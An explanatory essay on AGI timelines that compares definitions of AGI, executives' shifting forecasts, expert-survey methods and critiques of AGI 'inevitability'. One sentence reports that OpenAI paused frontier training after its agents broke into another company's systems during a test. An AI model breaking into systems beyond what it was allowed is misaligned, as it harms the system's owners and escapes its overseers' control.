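# When artificial general intelligence will arrive, and whether its arrival can be assumed

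## What is artificial general intelligence, and what is assumed when its arrival is forecast?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. "General" distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined the phrase in a 1997 conference paper that was soon forgotten. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently a few years afterwards, and this time it caught on (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). Several leading AI companies now name AGI as their goal.

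People in the field call a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive a timeline. In December 2026, the timelines of informed people ranged from 2027 to 2050 and beyond. People who disagree about the date often share an unstated belief that AI development is heading to AGI and that only the date is uncertain. This belief, "the presumption" for short, combines several separate claims and depends on the term AGI, which different people use for different things.

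### Four definitions

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, it doesn't matter how a system works, provided it does the jobs better than people. The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, or whether manual work counts. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Kahn cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

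*Levels of AGI* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. It rates a system's depth of performance separately from its breadth, so a chess engine can get the highest rating for depth while having no generality. For general systems, the levels run from "Emerging", about equal to an unskilled person, through "Competent", at least equal to the median skilled adult, up to "Superhuman". The paper placed the leading language models at "Emerging". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out that the DeepMind paper reserved the older meaning of AGI for "Competent", which no public system had reached.

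*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its cognitive abilities. It measures these abilities with tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. The tests cover ten domains, including reasoning, mathematics, visual processing and the storage of new memories. Each domain counts for up to 10 points, and a total of 100 is AGI. The paper states that the score measures "human-level" rather than "economy-level" AI and does not directly predict automation. An AI could reach 100 while people still did most jobs, or it could take over a great deal of office work while scoring very low in one domain.

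Under a stricter definition, AGI is AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. No human meets this standard, since nobody is a leading chemist, tax lawyer and novelist at once. Some surveys of researchers use a standard about as high, "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is no longer at the frontier, but it has published scores in every domain of the psychological battery. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it 57 points, against 27 for GPT-4 from 2023. It scored the full 10 for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 for visual processing and 0 for storing new memories. It therefore doesn't meet their definition, and with those gaps it doesn't meet the top-expert standard either. On DeepMind's scale it would count as "Emerging" AGI. We can't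 tell whether it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter because, as Aguilera Briones notes of current systems in general, nobody can apply an economic definition without evidence that the AI replaces labour. GPT-5 clearly qualifies as AGI only under a loose standard. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that today's systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and found that it held up only if task performance is all that counts.

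The total of 57 is open to dispute. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the domains equally, because an AI that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still gets 9 points from speed, though it is doubtful that a system unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that differ in how much a weak domain lowers the total. It raises each domain score to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls to 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any domain score is zero, as one of GPT-5's is. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, avoids the problem differently. It also lists ten faculties, but by Kahn's account it requires a system to match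 the median adult in all ten.

Progress in one domain can therefore leave the verdict unchanged. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a later model would not score higher on the battery for proving theorems that no human could prove.

### The claim that AGI already exists

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman's test was whether an AI could "start, grow, and run a successful technology company" (Keegan, *Jensen Huang*) worth $1 billion. Huang added at once that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. His claim thus depended on a test that few researchers accept. Later in the same conversation he considered a harder task, building Nvidia as he had done, and put the odds of 100,000 AI agents managing it at zero.

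Four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made a more considered case in Nature in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. Part of their evidence is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Johnson writes in the university's own report of their argument that the future Alan Turing imagined in 1950 "is here".

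Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that such claims succeed only by redefining AGI and "weakening the term". They argue that the term originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar settings, whereas companies can train a model towards any known test. They also argue that quite different processes can produce the same answers. In one experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources, and their ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models tended to give a confident verdict.

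That experiment is a fair reason to distrust matching outputs, but their treatment of mathematics is now outdated. They attributed AI's solutions of open problems mainly to fast recombination of known techniques, and suggested that some of the problems were more obscure than hard. By October, *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described AI as solving, sometimes without human help, problems that professional researchers had failed to solve.

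Their history is half right. Gubrud's 1997 definition was demanding, requiring systems usable in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Legg's is much milder. His "natural minimum bar" is that an AI can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically do, and a sympathetic judge might decide that today's models meet it. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French non-profit SaferAI, offers a simpler explanation in HotNews' *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). He says the term made sense when AI could only play chess and Go, but has lost that meaning now that systems are already fairly general.

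### A forecast that nobody can score

Benaich, an investor, publishes the State of AI Report every autumn with predictions for the following twelve months, and he grades the previous year's. The last of the nine predictions in the October 2026 edition reads, in full, "AGI 2027." State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives no definition or test for it.

The same series shows how a clear definition makes a prediction easier to judge. In 2025 Benaich predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from AI agents at checkout, and that advertising spending on such agents would reach $5 billion. Agents did make purchases, and one founder reported roughly $1 billion in annual transactions. But Benaich could not establish that either threshold had been met, so he marked the prediction a miss, and readers learned that the trend was real but still small.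 A vaguer prediction from 2018, that deep learning would continue to dominate discussion without major alternatives, received a "partial" with the remark that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this".

*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean commentary, concludes that nobody can mark the prediction "AGI 2027" right or wrong. A reader who uses DeepMind's ladder could call it correct today, because the leading models have been "Emerging AGI" since 2023. A reader who uses the ten-domain battery would wait for a score of 100, and neither reader would have a rule for correcting the other. Lee contrasts this with LEAP, a standing panel of forecasters whose organisers define the threshold before asking for a date. Their threshold is AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

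Lee also considers an argument for leaving AGI undefined, which is that the choice of definition partly determines the forecast date, so it may be more honest not to choose one. But readers then supply their own definitions. In Hong Kong, etnet's *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」* (2026) reported the prediction with its own definition, AI that surpasses the broad level of human intelligence, and told readers they were living in the last year before it arrived.

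### Five claims inside the presumption

Even with a definition in place, the presumption contains five claims that can come apart:

1. AGI is possible.
2. It will come eventually.
3. Present methods lead to it.
4. It will come by a given date.
5. It will come whatever people decide.

The best evidence that AGI is possible is the human brain, a physical object with general intelligence. No known law forbids people from building another object that has it. But something can be possible and never be built. Physics also permits a city on the floor of the Atlantic, and whether anyone ever builds one depends on cost and will. Anyone who expects AGI eventually must also believe that research will go on for long enough, that no catastrophe or lasting ban will end it, and that the engineering is within human reach.

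Someone can believe all that and still think today's methods, chiefly training ever larger neural networks on ever more data, will not lead to AGI. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus, who also replied to the San Diego academics, rules out AGI in 2026 or 2027 and writes that faith in scaling as a route to it has dissipated. He points instead to hybrids of neural networks and classical programming. If his argument is sound, it counts against present methods and early dates, but not against the possibility of AGI.

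The success of present methods does not supply a date either. The total score on the battery rose by 30 points between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, and a straight line through the two totals reaches 100 in early 2029. But both models scored zero for storing new memories, and a straight line through those two scores stays at zero. The totals show that present methods work for many abilities, but not when, or whether, they will enable a model to store new memories.

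The earlier the forecast date, the more the forecast also relies on present methods, because a new approach would take years to invent and develop. A forecast of 2028 depends almost entirely on present methods being sufficient, while a forecast of 2070 leaves time for them to be replaced several times.

The claim that AGI will arrive whatever people decide is much stronger than the others, and trends are poor evidence for it because they record what happened while people chose to continue. Some developers hesitated in 2026. Benaich reports that OpenAI paused part of its frontier training that year after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability. Such pauses may be short, but a forecaster who ignores them is assuming something about human choices, whether or not they state it.

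### How to read a dated forecast

OpenAI's charter contains a forecast in disguise. The company promises to stop competing with another safety-minded project that gets close to AGI first, and gives as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." A forecaster who believes that the trigger has just been met holds a median forecast of about two years: the median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. A single date hides most of what the forecaster believes, so a careful forecast spreads probability over many. Here is an invented one, made at the end of 2026:

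| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2029 | 10% |
| AGI by the end of 2034 | 25% |
| AGI by the end of 2042 | 50% |
| AGI by the end of 2060 | 75% |
| AGI by the end of 2100 | 90% |
| AGI after 2100 | 4% |
| Never | 6% |

This forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, a 50% chance by 2042 (the median) and a 90% chance by 2100. The probability rises by 25 points between 2034 and 2042, so the chance of arrival in any one of those years is only about 3%, and the median is not a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2042. The forecast would not be proved wrong if AGI arrived in 2030 or had still not arrived by 2055. A newspaper could truthfully report either that the forecaster sees a real chance of AGI within three years or that the forecaster is not confident it will arrive this century.

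Some forecasters leave out "never" and give a median date that assumes AGI will arrive. In the table, that would shift the median by about a year, but the effect is serious when there is more doubt that AGI will arrive. Lee reports that the experts on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 and a median of 2050 if it does arrive by then. Half of 80% is 40%, so these answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the median without that condition is later. If a forecaster gives "never" more than a 10% chance, there is no date by which they think AGI is 90% likely to have arrived.

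Other conditions are easier to miss. Suppose the table holds only if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and the forecaster sees a 30% chance that somebody will, in which case AGI by 2042 has a probability of just 20%. The overall chance of AGI by 2042 is then

0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.41,

and the true median lies beyond 2042. Readers who see only the table have no means of knowing this.

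*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows how a forecast's conditions can be lost when others repeat it. HotNews notes that its writers presented it as one possibility among several, but a year later Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) was counting down to "that prophesied AGI moment". In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it described. They calculated that if that pace continued, the passage from fully automated coding to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. That range is not their forecast, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would delay progress before accounting for any speedup from AI itself.

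## Why is the arrival of AGI so often taken for granted?

The idea that technology is speeding up towards some end point is older than the computer. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later applied the law to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) finds much the same reasoning among the heads of today's AI companies. In both cases, someone extends the curve of a quantity that has grown steadily, and becomes surer of where it leads than of the steps in between.

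### From speculation to company mission

In 1965, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000, but his argument doesn't support that date, because it covers only what would happen after the machine was built.

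In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, published what Fisher and Severini identify as the first claim in print that a technological singularity was inevitable. The singularity is a point beyond which technology changes so fast that human life as we know it cannot continue. Vinge wrote that nobody could yet predict the technical process that would lead there, and that this was "not important". Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he argued that the singularity was inevitable because technology keeps accelerating, intelligent machines would build more intelligent ones, and people would stop at nothing to have them first because the advantage would be so great. The last reason, a claim about human behaviour, recurs in almost every later version of the argument.

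In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that matching the human brain would take about ten trillion operations a second. He compared the retina with computer programs that do a similar job, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. He projected the falling price of hardware forward and estimated that a personal computer would be that powerful around 2030. This date is only for the hardware, and someone must also know by then what software to run on it.

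Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later joined Google, went furthest. He granted that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-curve, but argued that a new technology takes over each time, so the chain of S-curves adds up to endless exponential growth. He traced the pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to the mid-2040s, when he expected human and artificial intelligence to merge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected such arguments in *Superintelligence* (2014) and relied on surveys of experts, from which he concluded that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini suspect that the surveys still reflected the older idea, because about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run.

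DeepMind and OpenAI both made AGI their purpose. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Hassabis still sums up its mission as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else" (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). Legg predicted at the time that AGI would take 20 years. When OpenAI was founded in 2015, its founders wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage it. Elon Musk, one of those founders, now says he wanted to counter Google's dominance but ended up speeding up AI: "It just seems like all roads lead to the acceleration of AI" (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years*).

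A company founded to build AGI has to work on the assumption that AGI can be built. When its staff say that AGI is coming, they are describing a plan as well as making a forecast, and listeners can easily confuse the two.

### Extending the curve

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026) of Anthropic cites the scaling laws, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document, as a reason to expect very capable AI soon. A scaling law relates the computing power used to train a model to the model's error, usually in predicting the next word of a text. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by about the same proportion, so the results lie close to a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. This pattern has held for years, which makes it tempting to extend the line.

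But the chart shows prediction error, and nobody knows what level of error corresponds to AGI, or whether any level does. To predict AGI from the chart, a forecaster must also claim that lower error will keep leading to broader ability. Amodei makes this claim openly, writing that with more computing and more training tasks, AI gets predictably better at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". The word "essentially" allows for some important exceptions, such as GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories.

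Even a perfect fit to past data leaves the future open. Suppose that some ability grows along an S-curve with a ceiling K:

f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here r is the growth rate and t₀ is the moment when the ability reaches half its ceiling. Early on, the curve is almost identical to the exponential K·e^(r(t − t₀)), which has no ceiling. The ratio of the S-curve to the exponential is 1 − f/K. So when the ability has reached 5% of its ceiling, the two curves differ by 5%, and ordinary scatter in the data can hide the difference.

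Kurzweil has argued over this for years with Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data he used. Modis says that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. Modis has also had trouble predicting where growth will level off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92% and is still rising.

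Hassabis said in spring 2026 that scaling still brought gains, "although they're a bit less than they were at the start", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. The smaller gains might be the beginning of a plateau or a brief slowdown before another method takes over, and we can't tell which from the trend alone.

### What company leaders have forecast

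Most people never look at a scaling chart. They hear dates from the heads of AI companies.

In January 2025 Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030 (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, 2025). Later that year he gave it a 50% chance of arriving within five to ten years (Yeniçağ, *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*). At Davos in January 2026 he repeated "5 to 10 years" without giving odds. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) compares that remark with one he made at Stanford a few months later, "2030 plus or minus a year". In October 2026 he shortened his estimate to two or three years, so 2028 or 2029, and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer" (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026).

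Over 21 months, his forecast moved several years later and then returned to roughly where it had started, so "nearer and nearer" describes only the second half of that period. Throughout, he kept the same demanding definition of AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. He has proposed testing for AGI by training an AI on what physicists knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

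Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has given the earliest date. In February 2026 he was talking about 2028, according to NDTV. In August he told TIME that OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI before the end of 2026, a forecast that will come true if he decides to call one of the company's systems AGI. His head of research, Mark Chen, estimated that the company was about 80% of the way there, but Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) points out that no scale exists for measuring such a percentage. On 1 December, Altman told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe and that he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

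Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. In January 2025 he expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, but might also be considerably further off. Both estimates put the earliest arrival in 2027. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

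Musk, who now runs the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that AI would be smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years". In July 2026 he told The Economist that AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence, a much higher bar, in about five years, and that he couldn't stop this even if he wanted to, according to Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years* (2026). Around the start of September he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline* (2026). Later that month he extended the prediction to every field and gave 2028 as the latest date, according to Jin's *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (2026). His latest date for AI that beats any individual person has thus moved from 2026 to 2028.

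Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has spoken of a "wide consensus" that AGI is coming sooner rather than later. The predicted dates do cluster, but they refer to different things. Hassabis means an AI that could do what Einstein did, Altman means whatever he would call AGI, and Musk has used at least three different milestones. The predictions also aren't independent, because the four men run competing companies, watch the same results and answer one another in public. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously.

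### Investment and rivalry

AI companies have to order chips and data centres years before they know what they will earn. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, Ma (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that if you plan for revenue to grow tenfold a year and it grows only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt". After two such years, a company would have a quarter of the revenue it had planned for.

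Anthropic's spending commitments are easiest to justify by assuming that AGI will arrive. *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, in The Straits Times, reports that the prospectus for the company's share offering lists more than $500 billion of future spending and describes "Powerful AI" that can exceed top experts in nearly all cognitive domains. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the commitments for computing alone at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and at that rate it would take about twelve years of revenue to cover the computing commitments. Investors who buy the shares therefore need to believe that the company will become far larger. They don't need to believe in AGI, since revenue rose by 45% in that quarter alone, and four such quarters in a row would more than quadruple it.

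A company in this position has a motive to keep people believing that AGI is coming. It also has a motive to get the date right, because a forecast that is too early could ruin the company. Amodei cited this risk to explain why Anthropic spent cautiously.

Rivalry also supports the belief. A firm or government that thinks a competitor might reach AGI first has reason to start its own programme, even if it doubts that AGI is near. The competitor then takes the new programme as a sign that AGI is near. In September, Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian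 states must not build such AI first. All this shows how badly the competitors want AGI but gives very little evidence of how hard it is to build.

### Races, paths and levels

People who describe AI development as a race, a path or a ladder assume a single destination without having argued for one. A race has a finishing line, a path leads somewhere, and the levels of a ladder come in a fixed order. Chen's 80% makes sense only if somebody knows the total distance to AGI. Readers of DeepMind's list of levels naturally take an empty level for one that AI has not reached *yet*.

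Amodei uses this kind of language even when he argues for caution. In January he described humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" and compared the period to adolescence, which everyone who lives long enough goes through. In November he wrote of a "most treacherous stretch of the journey" on which the industry should steer well and slow down, but slowing down on a journey only delays the arrival and doesn't change the destination. If people talked about AI as they talk about electricity, as something that spreads from one use to another, they would have much less reason to ask when it will arrive.

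Inferring a whole theory of history from a few metaphors would be unfair. Amodei also warned in January that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines. But few people who read the metaphor in a headline also see his warning.

### The case that the belief is manufactured

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, set out the fullest version of the critics' case in *The AGI Mythology* (2025). It argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a future so valuable that no present harm can outweigh it. Its example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed the climate damage from data centres on the grounds that people are not set up to cooperate against climate change, so the best hope is to build AI that will solve the problem. The institute argues that the prospect of AGI also gives regulators an excuse to wait, because if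 one company doesn't build it, another supposedly will, and gives investors a reason to keep paying for larger models. It adds that people who warn of human extinction help the industry too, by advertising its products as immensely powerful.

The institute also argued that large models cannot create anything and can only compress and remix what people have already made. That claim now looks wrong, because AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, including, as Alberto notes, the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The institute could still be right about who benefits from talk of AGI, even if it is wrong about what AI can do.

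In a December 2025 essay for Noema magazine, James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argued that the belief in AGI's arrival reinforces itself. He says investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be there, and governments delay regulation to avoid holding back their own leading companies. In his view, this leaves other kinds of AI, such as modest, locally controlled systems for hospitals or farms, short of resources. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes the essay at length.

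Sociologists have studied this loop in other technologies since the 1990s, in a field called the sociology of expectations. In their view, a shared forecast changes people's behaviour whether or not it is accurate. A promise attracts money and talent. The researchers who accept the money must then deliver what was promised, and their results make the promise more credible. Neglected alternatives fall behind, which seems to confirm that they were worse.

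Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, is a standard example of a partly self-fulfilling prediction. Chip makers used it as a timetable. Each firm expected its rivals and suppliers to meet the next doubling and invested to keep up, which helped keep the law true. Vinge and Kurzweil both used Moore's law as a model for technology as a whole. They extrapolated the trend as if it were a fact of nature, although thousands of engineers were working to maintain it.

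Expecting a technology and funding it don't guarantee that it will arrive, though. The AI Now Institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it in the hope of broad advances in AI, partly because it feared competition from Japan, but the programme failed to meet its own goals.

The critics make two charges with conflicting implications. If AGI is a myth, it won't come and the money will be wasted. If the belief in AGI fulfils itself, AGI may well come, and the forecasters will have been right. Fisher and Severini accept the second possibility, writing that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Self-fulfilment is therefore a poor objection to an early date, but a better one to the claim that AGI will come whatever people decide, because the belief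 works by attracting money and talent, which people can direct elsewhere.

### What the critics leave unanswered

Many people who expect AGI soon have nothing to sell, and some would like to stop it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people who develop advanced AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030 or so. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) notes that Coxon and his former employer both expect frightening capabilities within months. It's hard to see Coxon's resignation as a sales technique. But having no stake doesn't make anyone a good forecaster, and Hinton has attributed his fears partly to being "mildly depressed".

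Amodei told a friend in 2007 that the singularity would arrive by 2040, and pressed his sister and friends to attend conferences about it, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*, which relays reporting by the New York Times. He had no AI company to promote then, so his belief can't have begun as a pitch to investors. But he held it more than a decade before the scaling laws he now gives as his reason, which lends some support to Fisher and Severini's view that the idea came before the technical evidence.

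Warnings from people who still run AI companies are harder to interpret. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and observes that slowing work at the frontier would protect the companies already there. Within hours, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's proposal for an industry slowdown, but they have given up little so far by doing so. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could merely hold back what they release. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

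Even if all of these leaders spoke from self-interest, they could still be right. Self-interest only makes their forecasts less informative. For example, someone might think there is a 30% chance that AGI is near, then hear a company head announce that it is. If the company head would say so with 90% probability if it were true and 80% if it were false, the listener's estimate should rise to about 33%. If a speaker with nothing to gain would say so with 90% probability if it were true but only 30% if it were false, the estimate should rise to about 56%. These numbers are invented, but neither announcement should lower the estimate, because both speakers are more likely to say AGI is near if it is. Showing that the leaders profit from the belief therefore weakens their forecasts as evidence for early AGI, but it isn't evidence against early AGI.

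### How to tell a manufactured belief from a well-founded one

A person whose belief is well founded can say what would change it. Hassabis does fairly well by this test. He keeps to one definition, has moved his date in both directions, and names abilities that are still missing, including learning continuously from experience and remembering reliably over long tasks. If those problems are no closer to being solved in 2028 than they are now, anyone will be able to see that he was wrong. Altman's forecast for 2026 does badly because he also judges whether it has come true. Musk's claim about digital work by the end of 2027 is bold but reasonably easy to check.

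It also matters whether outsiders can repeat the reasoning. A remark like "I'm updating nearer and nearer" includes no data or steps for them to follow. When a forecaster publishes the data and shows how it leads to the predicted date, people with no stake in the outcome can find the mistakes. If they keep arriving at similar dates, self-interest becomes a poor explanation of the forecast.

Belief in AGI is hardest to assess when it produces its own evidence, since spending on AI is bound to yield some progress. Larger funding rounds and company heads' predictions that AGI will arrive soon mainly show that people believe in it. Results that confidence alone can't produce are better evidence. Investors who believe in AGI can pay for larger data centres, but their belief won't make a model retain what it learned yesterday. If researchers solve that problem, they will have removed a known obstacle,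 whatever anyone hoped to gain by it.

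## What do surveys of experts say, and how much depends on the wording?

Pollsters have asked thousands of AI researchers when machines will match people. Most of these researchers don't run a company and gain little by naming an early date. The latest large survey produced two years, 2042 and 2098, for events that sound almost identical. The difference comes from what the pollsters asked and how they combined the answers, but newspapers usually report the result as a single year.

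### From many answers to one date

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported one of the earlier polls. They asked four groups, including conference participants and the 100 most-cited authors in the field, by what year they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist. They defined this as AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. For the 50% chance, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Changing the last few answers from 2200 to 3000 would raise the mean but leave the median, which is the middle answer, unchanged.

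AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the largest series of such surveys, and it uses more of each answer. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) sets out the method. Each respondent supplies three points, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. The analysts then fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve in which the chance of arrival within *t* years is

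F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du

Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and Γ(k) scales it so that it climbs from 0 towards 1. The analysts choose k and θ to bring the curve as close as possible to the three points. They then average the curves of all *n* respondents, year by year:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. In 2023 it came from 1,714 curves.

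Averaging curves can give a different result from averaging dates. Suppose there are only two respondents. Ann gives the three points above, and Ben gives 10% within 30 years, 50% within 60 and 90% within 120. The midpoint of their 50% dates is 35 years. But after 22 years Ann's curve is at about 95% and Ben's at about 5%, so the average of the two curves has already reached 50%. People who confidently expect an early arrival therefore pull the published date towards their own.

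The gamma curve also always approaches 100%, so it can't represent a respondent who thinks there is a real chance that AGI will never arrive. This has little effect on the 50% date, which depends mostly on the points that respondents supplied. But the later part of the published curve rises towards 100% because of the formula, whatever the respondents believe.

### Every task or every occupation

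AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Its definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts also asks some respondents about the "full automation of labor", which applies the same standard to every occupation.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Their averaged answers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116. AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 round only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's Hungarian account of that round, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 50% dates had moved to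 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% | Full automation, 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The two dates are in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. No respondent contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts randomly assigned each person to one question or the other. But random assignment also means that the two groups should hold much the same views, so the gap must come from the questions.

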